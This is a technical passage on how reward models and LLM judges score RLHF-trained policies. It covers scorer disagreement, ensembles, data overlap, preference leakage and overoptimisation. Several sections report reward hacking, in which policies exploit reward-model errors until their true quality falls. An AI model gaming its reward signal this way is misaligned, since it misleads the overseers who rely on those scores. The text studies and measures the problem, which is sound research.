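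| Alpaca2, rejection sampling | 1.582 | 1.231 | 35.78% | 20.89% | 43.33% | +14.9 |

The table doesn't name the judge, but it was almost certainly GPT-4. The paper describes using GPT-4 to judge all the test responses, with ties allowed. The human annotators instead marked one response in each pair as selected and the other as rejected. They also judged only 100 prompts, so one verdict per prompt would give whole percentages.

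GPT-4 judged each pair of responses in both orders and had to give reasons before its verdict. A policy won if GPT-4 preferred its response in both orders, or in one order with a tie in the other. The stated rules don't cover opposite verdicts, which the team may have counted as ties.

GPT-4 and both scorers rank rejection sampling as the weakest method. Both scorers rank Alpaca2-DPO above Alpaca2-APO-RRHF, but GPT-4 reverses that order. In its comparisons against Alpaca2, the RRHF policy's lead is about six points larger than the DPO policy's, with a standard error of about 1.4 if GPT-4 judged all 4,664 prompts. Two scorers with a tau of 0.95 can therefore rank two policies in the same order that another evaluator reverses.

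DPO has more wins than RRHF under the same conditions but also more losses, a difference that is not visible in average scores. Excluding ties, Alpaca2-RRHF wins 86% of its comparisons and Alpaca2-DPO wins 82%. DPO may produce larger improvements on many prompts and more bad responses on others.

GPT-4's verdict isn't necessarily correct. Its instructions ranked helpfulness above harmlessness and asked for "abundant" information, while HH gives the two criteria roughly equal space. GPT-4 also wrote most of the answers that the reward models used in APO training learned to favour, so it may rate APO policies higher because their answers resemble its own. This could explain why it disagrees with the scorers, since Alpaca2-APO-RRHF used APO and Alpaca2-DPO did not.

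Human judgements would help here, but Cheng and colleagues used them only to compare the ordinary Alpaca2 policy with its APO version for each training method. People and GPT-4 each made this comparison on 100 HH prompts, considering both helpfulness and harmlessness, and the team reports that both evaluations support APO. With 100 prompts, people would have to prefer one version on roughly 60 of them to show a difference.

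The human and GPT-4 evaluations don't help resolve the four reversals either, because they don't cover every policy involved. Each reversed pair includes Alpaca2-Golden, LLaMA-2-Chat or Alpaca-APO-DPO, and neither people nor GPT-4 evaluated those three.

### How equally accurate reward models diverge

RM-Test and RM-All are almost equally accurate on HH test pairs, and so are many reward models that disagree far more about a policy. This can happen because preference pairs often fail to determine which features of a response matter. Suppose the preferred response in every training pair is better than the rejected one by one unit of accuracy and one unit of detail. Consider two reward models:

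- r₁ = 0.9 × accuracy + 0.1 × detail
- r₂ = 0.1 × accuracy + 0.9 × detail

Both scorers rate the preferred response exactly 1 point higher in every pair, and so predict a 73% chance that people prefer it. They have the same loss, preference accuracy and calibration error. Testing them on more pairs of the same kind would not distinguish them.

Now a policy trained to earn high rewards starts writing answers with three more units of detail and one less unit of accuracy. The first reward model lowers the score by 0.6, a predicted 35% chance that people prefer the new answer. The second raises it by 2.6, a predicted 93% chance. Detail and accuracy no longer move together, so the result now depends on how each model weights them, which the training data left open.

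This is called underspecification. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that optimising a policy's responses against one reward model did not necessarily improve the reward measured by another model trained on the same data. Two scorers can therefore disagree about a trained policy even when they were trained on the same preference data.

*Adversarial Preference Optimization* also shows that a reward model's accuracy on familiar pairs can be a poor guide to how well it works in training. In one variant, the team trained each reward model from the previous round's version instead of restarting from LLaMA-7B. The second-round reward model was 63.61% accurate on HH test pairs and produced the highest-scoring policy of that round. The third-round model was slightly more accurate, at 64.23%, but training the policy with it failed. The failure could have had other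 causes, since the policy had also changed by then and both reward models were poorly calibrated, with errors of about 0.09.

### What an ensemble can correct

One response to such disagreement is to use several reward models together, as an ensemble, and average their scores. Suppose each has the same error variance σ², and their errors have a correlation of ρ. The average of K reward models then has an error variance of

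σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/K].

With a correlation of 0.6, five reward models reduce the variance by 32%, and adding more cannot bring the reduction above 40%. With a correlation of 0.2, five reduce it by 64%. Making the reward models less alike can therefore help more than adding similar ones.

Eisenstein and colleagues compared two ways of making the reward models in an ensemble differ. In one, the reward models started from the same pretrained language model and differed only in the random seed for reward training. In the other, they started from language models pretrained with different seeds. The team used both kinds of ensemble to train policies by reinforcement learning and to pick the best of several responses. Both kinds generalised better than a single reward model, and different pretraining seeds worked better than different reward-training seeds.

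Neither kind of ensemble eliminated reward hacking, in which a policy earns high rewards by exploiting a reward model's errors. Some faults remained because every member of the ensemble made similar errors. RM-Test and RM-All are more like the less diverse ensemble because they share a pretrained model, although their training data differ. Averaging their scores would do little to correct errors they inherited from LLaMA-7B or HH.

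Taking the lowest score is more cautious than taking the average. If three reward models give one response 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, and another 0.0, 1.2 and 2.4, the second has the higher average but the first has the higher minimum. Using the minimum in training discourages responses that score well on only some of the reward models. The scores have to be comparable, though, and each reward model has its own offset for every prompt. A researcher can remove the offsets by subtracting each model's score for the same reference response, and then put the differences on a common scale.

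Much of the later work aims to reduce the computing resources that ensembles need. *UMM-RM* (2025), which proposes a reward model built from several specialised parts, describes one approach in which several output layers share a single language model. Another study found that ensembles using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights for each member, resisted reward hacking better than ensembles with only separate output layers. Other researchers average the weights of reward models trained under different conditions, or stress diversity among the reward signals. Averaging the weights leaves one model to run, but that model gives a single score, which hides any disagreement.

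Reward models from different developers don't always provide that diversity. Among the seven open reward models that Yang tested, the average correlation between rankings of demographic groups was 0.91 for income and 0.83 for political party, but 0.42 for education, 0.30 for ethnicity and 0.05 for US citizenship.

The seven models were less consistent about stereotypes. One of Yang's tests offers a stereotyped answer, an unstereotyped answer and an answer that the facts are unknown. Some reward models tended to favour the stereotyped answer, and others tended to favour "unknown". If a prompt lacks the necessary facts, the first group would score a policy higher for guessing, and the second would score it higher for declining to answer.

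Disagreement can also grow during training, as it did between the training and reference models in the 2026 experiment with generative reward models. When two scorers agree about the starting model but diverge during training, the policy has most likely begun to exploit features that only one of them scores too highly.

### Noise, different values or a scorer's error

A disagreement can have three main causes: chance, a difference in what the scorers' training data reward, or an error by one of the scorers. A researcher can begin with chance, using scores for the same responses from both scorers. For each prompt i, let d₁ᵢ and d₂ᵢ be the lead of policy A over policy B on each scorer, and s₁ and s₂ the standard deviations of those leads. The disagreement on the prompt is

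Dᵢ = d₁ᵢ/s₁ − d₂ᵢ/s₂,

and its mean and standard error show whether the scorers differ by more than the choice of prompts would explain.

This test can detect a disagreement that separate tests on each scorer would miss. For Alpaca2-Golden and Alpaca2-RRHF, suppose both standard deviations are 1.5 and the leads on the two scorers have a correlation of 0.8. RM-Test's gap of 0.05 would be only 2.3 standard errors from zero, but the disagreement between the scorers would be about 11 standard errors from zero. With thousands of prompts, the choice of prompts will rarely explain a reversal.

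A more serious possibility is that the disagreement comes from chance in training the scorers. To test this, the researcher trains several copies of each scorer with different random seeds and compares the policies with every copy. If some copies of RM-Test rank Alpaca2-Golden above Alpaca2-RRHF and others rank it below, the reversal is weak evidence about the preference sets. If every copy of RM-Test gives one order and every copy of RM-All gives the other, the extra data probably caused the reversal. Training several copies is practical for a scorer like RM-Test because its training run is short.

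When two scorers disagree because of their training data, researchers can look for the feature responsible by checking whether the disagreement varies with prompt type, response length or refusal. They may find that the scorers reflect different values. For example, one scorer may favour cautious responses because its annotators did, while the other favours complete answers. Collecting more prompts won't settle which is right, so the researchers have to decide which behaviour they want and should report both scores.

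Human annotators need to read the responses to find out whether one of the scorers is wrong. The most informative prompts are those on which the scorers prefer different policies. Suppose this happens on 10% of the 4,664 prompts, or about 466. A random sample of 100 prompts would include only about ten of these, so it is more useful to draw all 100 from the 466. If the annotators side with RM-Test on 70 of the 100, RM-All is probably overrating something in the responses it prefers. If they split about evenly and often disagree with each other, the responses may be equally good, or the annotators may be applying different standards. Asking them for reasons would help to show which.

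The annotators should also judge some prompts on which the scorers agree, without seeing the scores. Those are the only prompts on which they can find an error that both scorers make.

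## How shared data and shared models bias the scores

A scorer can share preference pairs, prompts, a base model, the writer of the responses, or the rater who compared them with the rest of an experiment. With any of these overlaps, the scorer may reward the same errors that the policy's training rewarded, which raises the policy's score without improving its responses.

The earlier example of rejection sampling from four equally good responses shows how large this effect can be. If each reward model's errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the training reward model overrates the chosen response by 1.03 points on average. If the two models' errors have a correlation of ρ, the scorer overrates the same response by

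1.03 × ρ

points on average. With a correlation of zero, the scorer correctly finds no gain. With a correlation of 0.5, it reports a gain of about 0.5 points, although the responses are no better than before.

### When one metric selects and another evaluates

Translation researchers have measured this effect with automatic metrics. Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, call it metric interference, which occurs when developers use the same metric, or a related one, both to improve a system and to evaluate it. In one experiment, the language model Tower-v2-7B wrote 20 candidate translations of each sentence, and a metric picked one of them. The baseline was the model's ordinary output, with no metric involved. These are the results for English to Chinese (lower is better for MetricX, higher for the others):

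| Selection | COMET | CometKiwi | xCOMET | BLEURT | MetricX | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.22 | 81.23 | 87.27 | 72.89 | 1.40 | 43.23 |
| By COMET | 88.38 | 81.95 | 87.95 | 72.55 | 1.30 | 39.75 |
| By BLEURT | 87.06 | 81.65 | 87.61 | 74.33 | 1.29 | 38.91 |

COMET and BLEURT each gave the highest score to the translations it had selected. Scores from CometKiwi and xCOMET, which belong to the same family as COMET, rose nearly twice as much when COMET made the selection as when BLEURT did. MetricX scored the two selections about equally. A developer who selected with COMET and checked the result with xCOMET would conclude that COMET was the better selector, but the MetricX scores don't support that conclusion.

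chrF compares character sequences with a human reference, so its fall could simply reflect different word choices in the selected translations. But Pombal and colleagues found a similar distortion when they compared COMET with human ratings. The distortion was concentrated in a minority of translations, and COMET and chrF still agreed on whether a translation had improved in about 63% of cases.

Interference was milder when the metric influenced only the training data. The team trained copies of a small model on 80,000 translation examples chosen at random or by one of three metrics. Each metric gave its best score to the copy trained on its own selection. Yet by most metrics, the selected examples were better than random ones, so the metrics differed mainly in which selection they ranked best.

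*Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (2025) guards against this bias by using one version of CometKiwi only to select translations, then evaluating them with five other metrics and, for English to Japanese, human ratings. One of the five metrics, xCOMET, is related to CometKiwi, so its result is weaker evidence than the others.

### Five overlaps in the 2023 experiments

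The experiments in *Adversarial Preference Optimization* contain all five kinds of overlap:

| Shared element | Where the overlap occurs | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Preference pairs | RM-Test and RM-All trained on all the pairs behind RM-Base | Raises the scores of policies trained with a reward model |
| Prompts | GPT-4-LLM reuses the Alpaca instructions, on which most of the policies had trained | Small; may lower RM-All's scores for the starting models |
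| Writer | GPT-4 wrote answers for GPT-4-LLM, for the Golden policies and for the APO reward models | Raises RM-All's scores for Golden policies, and perhaps for APO policies |
| Rater | The same annotators labelled HH for all three reward models; GPT-4 rated GPT-4-LLM and judged the policies | Makes the evaluators agree more than independent ones would |
| Base model | All three reward models and Alpaca start from LLaMA-7B | Makes the reward models' errors more alike; may favour Alpaca |

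These effects don't all favour the same policies. In the paper's comparison of RRHF with direct fine-tuning on GPT-4's answers, for example, the shared pairs favour RRHF on both scorers, while the shared writer favours the Golden policies on RM-All.

### Shared preference pairs

If a scorer and a training reward model learn from the same pairs, they learn the same labelling mistakes. Policies that learn to exploit those mistakes then score too highly. The pairs used to train RM-Base make up about 23% of RM-Test's training data. The APO reward models learned from the same HH pairs, so the overlap affects all 12 policies trained with a reward model. Cheng and colleagues didn't measure how much the overlap raised the policies' scores.

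Their results can still be used to estimate how much better a scorer does on pairs from its own training data, which is a related effect. The validation pairs in the table are the 10,000 from the part of HH used for the policies.

| Reward model | Trained on the validation pairs | Test accuracy | Validation accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-All | Yes | 72.98% | 76.51% | +3.53 |
| RM-Test | Yes | 72.34% | 75.69% | +3.35 |
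| RM-Base | No | 63.04% | 63.18% | +0.14 |
| APO, first round, for Alpaca | No | 66.73% | 65.97% | −0.76 |
| APO, third round | No | 67.56% | 66.74% | −0.82 |
| APO, second round, continued from the first | No | 63.61% | 64.93% | +1.32 |

Judging by RM-Base alone, the two sets of pairs seem equally difficult, and exposure seems to add about 3.4 points. The paper gives results for 11 unexposed reward models in all, and their differences between the two sets average almost exactly zero. But these differences range from −0.82 to +1.32, so the effect of exposure could be anywhere from about two to just over four points.

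The calibration errors support the same explanation. RM-Test's error rises from 0.010 on the test pairs to 0.025 on the validation pairs, and RM-All's rises from 0.011 to 0.029. Ten of the 11 unexposed reward models instead have a lower error on the validation pairs. The error for RM-Test and RM-All probably rises because they get more of the familiar pairs right than their predicted probabilities imply.

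The 3.4 points apply to labeled responses that the scorer was trained on. The policies write new responses to test prompts outside that training data, so the 3.4 points should not be subtracted from any policy's score. The estimate also comes from a single pass through the data, and a scorer trained on the same pairs several times would probably memorize more of them.

A much larger gap appears in a study where the researchers didn't know which pairs the scorer had seen. *Taming AI Bots* (Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues, 2023) tested whether general language models could pick the preferred response when prompted with two examples. For comparison, the researchers used the best public reward models they could find, including OpenAssistant's second deberta-v3-large model for HH and WebGPT comparisons. The WebGPT set has no official test split, so they made one at random and warned that the reward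 model might have trained on some of the test items.

The reward model scored 76.7% on Soatto and colleagues' WebGPT test items, 15 points above the 61.57% that OpenAssistant reports on its own validation split. The two tests also differ in other ways. Soatto and colleagues kept only samples of up to 200 tokens, and they may have handled ties differently, since always choosing the same label would have scored 57.3% on their test set. On HH, which does have an official test split, the reward model scored 71.4% on the helpfulness part and 72.0% on the harmlessness part, only two or three points above OpenAssistant's figure of 69.25%. Exposure to the test items during training is therefore probably the main reason for the WebGPT gap, though confirming this would require the original split.

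In this experiment, the inflated reference made the language models look further behind than they were. Alpaca-7B, for example, scored 68.9%. GPT-3 scored 78.6%, and WebGPT was the only one of the six datasets where it beat the reference. OpenAI made both GPT-3 and the WebGPT comparisons, so GPT-3 could have had the same advantage.

Researchers can avoid this uncertainty by splitting the data themselves. In *West-of-N*, Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024) study creating extra preference pairs by sampling up to 64 responses to a prompt and pairing the best with the worst. To evaluate the resulting policies, they trained a separate scorer, the Autorater, on the *test* split of the human preference data. The reward models under study used only the training split, so they shared no training pairs with the Autorater. They measured the Autorater's accuracy on the training split, which it had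 not seen.

The Autorater compares two responses and picks the better one, but the same principle applies to a scorer that returns a single number. The Autorater and the reward models trained on different pairs, but most of the reward models learned from the same annotators and response writers as the Autorater. In the summarisation and HH experiments, both also started from T5 models. Pace and colleagues computed win rates on 1,000 test prompts, and if these came from the test split used to train the Autorater, it had already seen the prompts with other responses. They also used GPT-4 as a second judge, which had much less in common with the reward models.

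### Shared prompts

A scorer trained on a test prompt with other responses may learn more about what people want from an answer to that prompt. This can make it more accurate without favouring any policy. Shared prompts become a problem when the responses are also related, or when researchers use them to test the scorer itself.

Alpaca and Alpaca2 learned to imitate a GPT-3 model's answers to the Alpaca instructions. GPT-4-LLM contains related responses, because it pairs GPT-4's answers to the same instructions with answers from GPT-3.5, a close relative of that GPT-3 model. GPT-4's answers probably win most of these pairs, so RM-All may have learned to give lower scores to the style that Alpaca and Alpaca2 imitate. If so, it underrates both starting models and exaggerates the gain from any training that moves a policy away from that style. The effect on comparisons between two trained policies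 should be smaller, since both started from the same style.

Prompts that appear in both a training set and a benchmark can also distort the benchmark's scores. Skywork's developers removed about 5,000 pairs from the first version of their preference set, leaving about 77,000, because the prompts overlapped with RewardBench's. Reward models trained on the first version had an unfair advantage on that benchmark, so a researcher who chose a scorer by its RewardBench accuracy could have picked one of them over a better model. RewardBench 2 uses mostly new prompts, but these can also end up in later training sets.

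### Shared writers and raters

A policy trained on a model's answers picks up some of that model's style, and a judge that favors the style may overrate the policy. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect with LLM judges. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and LLaMA-3.3-70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts, and the team fine-tuned separate copies of two smaller models, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B, on each set of answers. The three large models then judged these student models against each other on two benchmarks with 1,305 questions in total.

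The preference leakage score compares how two judges rate the same pair of students. For each student, it takes

(win rate from its own teacher − average win rate from both teachers) / average win rate from both teachers,

and averages the result over the two students. If each teacher gives its own student a 60% win rate, the other teacher gives that student 40%. The average is 50%, and the leakage score is (60 − 50)/50 = 20%.

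With GPT-4o and Gemini as teachers, the average score was 23.6% for Mistral students and 27.9% for Qwen students. With LLaMA and Gemini, it was 16.4% and 21.9%. With GPT-4o and LLaMA, it was close to zero. The score measures only the difference between two judges, so it would also be close to zero if GPT-4o and LLaMA both overrated the same style.

Li and colleagues then varied the relationship between the judge and the training data, using Mistral students and the GPT-4o and Gemini model families:

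| Relationship | Preference leakage score |
|---|---|
| The judge wrote the student's training answers | 23.6% |
| A model trained on the judge's answers wrote them, using the same instructions | 19.3% |
| The same, using different instructions | 22.3% |
| A model from the judge's family and series wrote them | 8.9% |
| A model from another series in the judge's family wrote them | 2.8% |
| The judge only compared the student's own responses, for DPO | 5.2% |
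| The student saw a few of the judge's answers in its prompt, without training on them | −2.7% |

In the DPO experiment, GPT-4o and Gemini supplied preferences between the student's own responses, so the student never imitated their text. The leakage score was less than a quarter of the score for direct imitation. Sharing a writer therefore caused more bias than sharing a rater in these experiments, although DPO may also have changed the students less overall.

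The judges were about as accurate as random guessing at identifying their own students' responses. But a small BERT classifier could tell with 82.4% accuracy which of three students had written a response, so the teachers had left recognisable traces. Much of the bias evidently came from presentation. In another test, with newer judges, rewriting the responses to remove stylistic features cut the score for the GPT and Gemini pair from 17.5% to 9.0%, and rewriting the format cut it to 9.8%.

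Li and colleagues also compared GPT-4's judgments with people's preferences, which the leakage score doesn't measure. They collected human-labelled comparisons in which one response came from a model related to GPT-4, such as Vicuna, and had GPT-4 judge them. GPT-4's error rate was 17.8 points higher when people preferred the other model's response than when they preferred the related model's. This difference is a_A − a_B in the formula for the measured win rate, where A is the related model. If people preferred the two models equally often, GPT-4 would add half of this difference, 8.9 points, to the related model's win rate, raising it from 50% to about 59%.

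In the 2023 experiments, the Golden policies have the strongest link of this kind to GPT-4, because they imitated its answers directly. The bias would explain why RM-All ranked Alpaca2-Golden above policies that RM-Test preferred. RM-All's link to GPT-4 is indirect, since it only learned from GPT-4's answers and ratings. Li and colleagues count a judge that learned from the writer as related to it, but they tested inheritance only in the reverse case, where the data writer had learned from the judge.

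The APO policies learned from their own responses, as in the DPO experiment, and only their reward models learned from GPT-4's answers. The bias in their favour is therefore likely to be smaller than for the Golden policies.

RM-Test also has some writer overlap. About 1,700 of the roughly 20,000 Golden training answers are preferred HH replies, which RM-Test was trained to score highly. These are less than a tenth of the total, so the effect is probably small.

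The experiments by Pace and colleagues included reward models trained on AI-labelled pairs. For most of these, the team used PaLM 2 to label the pairs, so that GPT-4 could judge the policies without having also supplied the training labels. The AI-labelled reward models still did well when GPT-4 was the judge, and the team says this might reflect a bias in the evaluation. Two AI raters can share preferences even if different companies built them.

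### Shared base models

A reward model also keeps some preferences from the language model it started as. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, examined ten leading reward models based on either Llama or Gemma. They had each reward model score every token in its vocabulary as a one-word answer to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. They compared the ranks of words linked to agency, such as "success" and "skills", with those of words linked to communion, such as "love" and "friends".

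Across 27 positive versions of the prompt, the Llama reward models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma ones did, and the Gemma reward models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for 27 versions that asked about the worst thing. The ten highest-scoring tokens included an average of five communion words and no agency words for Gemma reward models, and 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for Llama reward models. In an earlier study, two reward models from the same developer, trained on the same preference data, differed in the same way, with the Gemma one scoring variants of "Love" highest and the Llama one scoring variants of "Freedom" highest.

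The difference was already there before any preference training. Christian and colleagues found the same pattern in the probabilities that the pretrained models gave to these words. To find the largest differences across the whole vocabulary, they used the measure

½(p + q) × (log q − log p),

where p is a word's probability under Gemma and q its probability under Llama. A word with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.4 gets 0.3 × 0.69, or about 0.21. If the probabilities are one in a billion and one in a million, the ratio is far larger, but the result is almost zero because neither model would use the word. "Freedom" had the highest value of all tokens. "Love" had the second lowest, after a formatting mark.

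To test whether preference data removes the difference, the team trained pairs of reward models, one from a three-billion-parameter Llama and the other from a two-billion-parameter Gemma, on the same data with the same settings. On Skywork's 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed early in training but stopped shrinking about a third of the way through. With a different preference dataset, it took roughly 100,000 pairs or more to mitigate the difference. Reward models based on Qwen still differed from both after 100,000 pairs. A large gap also remained between Llama and Gemma reward models that other researchers trained on more than 630,000 preference pairs, but their method deliberately preserves some of the base model's abilities, which may also preserve its preferences.

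By this standard, the roughly 20,000 pairs behind RM-Base were probably too few to overcome the preferences of LLaMA-7B, and RM-Test's 86,000 may have been too few as well. The threshold is only a rough guide, because Christian and colleagues used other base models and trained only a small set of added weights. If both reward models did keep some of LLaMA-7B's preferences, their errors are correlated, and RM-Test will overrate policies trained with RM-Base. A scorer may also favour text to which its own base model assigns high probability. That would raise Alpaca's scores relative to Alpaca2's, though LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-2-7B are probably similar enough to keep the effect small.

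The evidence for inherited preferences comes mostly from single-word responses. The earlier study found similar patterns in somewhat longer responses, but neither study measured how much a shared base model changes the ranking of two policies. The case for using a different base model therefore rests more on the likelihood that models with the same base make correlated errors than on a known bias in the scores.

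### Weighing overlap against accuracy

A scorer that shares no data or models with an experiment avoids these biases, but it may have had too little training on prompts like the ones it has to score. For example, the first version of OpenAssistant's deberta-v3-large model was about 56% accurate on HH, and the second was about 69% accurate. The first version's model card doesn't list HH among its training sets, which supports the earlier inference that only the second version trained on it.

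The factor 2a − 1, which shrinks the true margin in the formula for the measured win rate, is about 0.11 for the first version and 0.39 for the second. The first version would need about 12 times as many prompts as the second to detect the same difference between two policies.

Low accuracy also makes a scorer's results more sensitive to any bias it has. If people prefer policy A on 60% of prompts, the first version would measure a lead of only 1.1 points over an even split, and a difference of 2.2 points between a_A and a_B would be enough to erase it. Erasing the second version's lead would take a difference of 7.7 points. The first version is therefore safer only if it is almost free of bias, and a lack of overlap doesn't guarantee that.

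A small loss of accuracy is worth accepting if the change removes a bias of even a few points. The Autorater in *West-of-N* was 71.3% accurate on summaries, 64.5% on HH helpfulness and 70.0% on HH harmlessness. The models that picked the best and worst responses for the new pairs had more training data and reached 72.5%, 66.9% and 71.4%. A scorer whose accuracy falls from 72% to 70% needs about 21% more prompts to detect the same difference.

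So it is usually better to train the scorer on the same kind of data as the training reward model, but on different pairs. A scorer for HH prompts should learn from responses to similar prompts, compared by people who apply the standards the researcher wants. The preferred responses should not come from a model that one of the policies imitates.

Researchers should also check whether an overlap equally affects the policies they are comparing. An APO policy and its ordinary counterpart share a base model and training prompts, and their reward models learned from the same HH pairs. Those overlaps should mostly cancel when a scorer compares the two policies. Only the APO policy has a link to GPT-4, so the effect of that link does not cancel. Because RM-Test never trained on GPT-4's answers or ratings, it is a better scorer than RM-All for this comparison. RM-Test also scores the APO policies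 higher, so GPT-4's part in RM-All's training can't fully explain their lead.

Cheng and colleagues could have avoided the shared pairs with little loss of accuracy by training RM-Test only on the 66,000 or so HH pairs that RM-Base didn't use. The gap between RM-Base and RM-Test implies a gain of about 4.4 points for each doubling of the data, compared with about 1.8 in *WebGPT*. By these estimates, dropping the shared pairs would have lowered RM-Test's accuracy by 0.7 to 1.7 points. The two models would still have shared annotators and a base model. Starting RM-Test from a model outside the LLaMA family would have removed the shared base model too, without giving up any more HH data.

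## What happens when the policy has been optimised

RM-Test reached 72% accuracy on pairs of responses from an older assistant. A trained policy's responses are different because training favours those that the training reward model overrates, and RM-Test may overrate many of them too. A scorer that is reliable on ordinary text can therefore fail on a trained policy's output.

### Noise and unfamiliar responses

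Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, start from Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In the simplest case, a response's score is its true reward X plus unrelated noise Z. If both follow normal distributions centred on zero, responses with a score of s have an average true reward of

s × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

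If the noise in the scores has the same variance as true quality, a response that scores 2 points above average is expected to be only 1 point better than average. The score exaggerates the improvement, but higher-scoring responses are still better on average, so this kind of noise can't explain why more training would make a policy worse.

A policy can get worse when it moves beyond the kinds of text the reward model learned from. If the longer answer is the better one throughout the preference data, the reward model learns to reward length. The policy then learns to write answers longer than any in the data, even though the extra words no longer help. A scorer trained on similar pairs has learned the same rule from the same range of lengths, so it will probably reward the extra words too.

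Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, found evidence of such a shift. They compared a reward model's internal representations of responses generated before and after reinforcement learning. The trained policy's responses that exploited the reward model lay far from the starting policy's responses, while its other responses stayed close. The pattern held for four language models and 15 datasets, although the team relied on GPT-4 to identify the exploitative responses.

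LLM judges can fail in the same way. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen2.5 model on school maths problems, with a slightly larger Qwen2.5 model as the judge. In one run the true reward collapsed, even though the judge had the correct answers. The researchers argue that policies often exploit sharp peaks in the reward, where a small change to a response greatly changes its score.

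### The gold reward model experiment

To find the point at which a policy starts to get worse, researchers need many judgements at many stages of optimisation, which would be very expensive to collect from people. Gao and colleagues used a gold reward model instead, meaning one whose scores they treated as the true reward. It had six billion parameters and came from OpenAI's InstructGPT project. The experiment had three steps:

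1. A policy wrote pairs of responses, and the gold model's scores determined which response in each pair was preferred. This gave 100,000 pairs, of which the team set aside a tenth for validation.
2. The team trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these pairs.
3. They optimised a policy against each smaller model, by PPO or best-of-n, and scored the results with both that model and the gold model.

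Best-of-n here means picking the top response without training the policy. The smaller models served as training reward models, and the gold model's scores were correct by definition. As optimisation continued, the training reward model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A training reward model with 12 million parameters scored "A sponge" highest of 10 responses, giving it 0.23, and the gold model gave it 0.48. The training model's highest-scoring response out of 100 described a tornado and got 0.90 from the training model and −0.34 from the gold model. Its highest-scoring response out of 30,000 described a pothole and got 0.95 and 0.55, so the gold score on a single prompt doesn't follow the smooth rise and fall of the average gold score.

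### The fitted curves

Gao and colleagues measured optimisation by the distance d = √KL, where KL is the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting policy. With the starting policy's gold score set to zero, the average gold score closely followed

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d).

The constants α and β depend on the training reward model and differ between the two methods. Roughly, α reflects how fast the gold score rises at first, and β reflects how strongly over-optimisation lowers it.

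For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting value at about 2.7 times that distance.

For best-of-n, the KL divergence depends only on the number of responses:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

For n = 16, this is 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.84. The table shows how the gold score would change if α were 1 and β were 0.25, values chosen only for illustration.

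| Responses per prompt, n | KL | Distance, d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The team chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, then tested its prediction in a new experiment with n up to 60,000. The test makes it less likely that the curve fits only the data used to choose it.

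Larger training reward models and more preference pairs both led to higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 pairs, the reward models were barely better than chance. Using four times as many pairs helped, but training on the same pairs four times didn't. A policy with six billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance. Adding a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training earlier.

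In the 2023 case, rejection sampling kept the best of four responses. This is mild selection, corresponding to a KL of 0.64, though the policy could drift further when trained on the selected responses. KL also can't be compared across methods, because reinforcement learning moves the policy much further in KL than best-of-n does for the same gain in reward.

DPO can over-optimise even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the curve used for reinforcement learning to DPO and related methods, with GPT-4 win rates in place of the gold score. The curve's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. The DPO policies in the 2023 comparison could therefore have been trained past their peak quality, and high scores from RM-Test and RM-All don't rule this out.

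Training a new reward model on fresh responses can reduce the loss. If the constants stay the same and the distances add up, splitting the optimisation into k rounds raises the final gold score by

β × d × log k.

APO also updates its reward model between rounds. However, the reward model learns from pairs in which GPT-4's answer always counts as the better one, not from new human comparisons, so this formula may not apply.

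The main limitation of the experiment is that it uses a gold reward model in place of human judgment. If the people who labelled its training data were impressed by confident but wrong answers, the gold model may have learned to reward those answers too, and the experiment would count them as improvements. Gao and colleagues also warn that reward models may closely resemble each other. If the training reward models agree with the gold model more than they agree with people, the experiment underestimates how far quality falls.

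### What an imperfect scorer would show

A real scorer is not a gold standard. It shares some of the training reward model's errors, so its score peaks later than the true reward does. A simplified version of the best-of-n curve shows how much later. Suppose the training reward model's score rises as αd while the true reward is αd − βd², so that the reward model overrates the policy by βd². If the scorer makes a share s of this error, its score is

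αd − (1 − s)βd²,

which peaks at d = α / (2(1 − s)β). At that point, the policy has kept

(1 − 2s) / (1 − s)²

of the largest possible gain in true reward.

| Share of the error in the scorer, s | Distance at the scorer's peak, relative to the true peak | True gain left at the scorer's peak |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 94% |
| 0.4 | 1.67 | 56% |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 0% |

A scorer with a fifth of the error is still a good guide to when to stop. The score from a scorer with half of the error keeps rising until the policy has lost its whole gain. Real curves won't follow these formulas exactly, but a falling score is a clear warning, and a rising score is only weak evidence that the policy is still improving.

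Because RM-Test overlaps with RM-Base, its share of the error could be large. Cheng and colleagues report no measurement that would give s. Estimating it would require human judgements of policies at several stages of training.

### More recent best-of-n experiments

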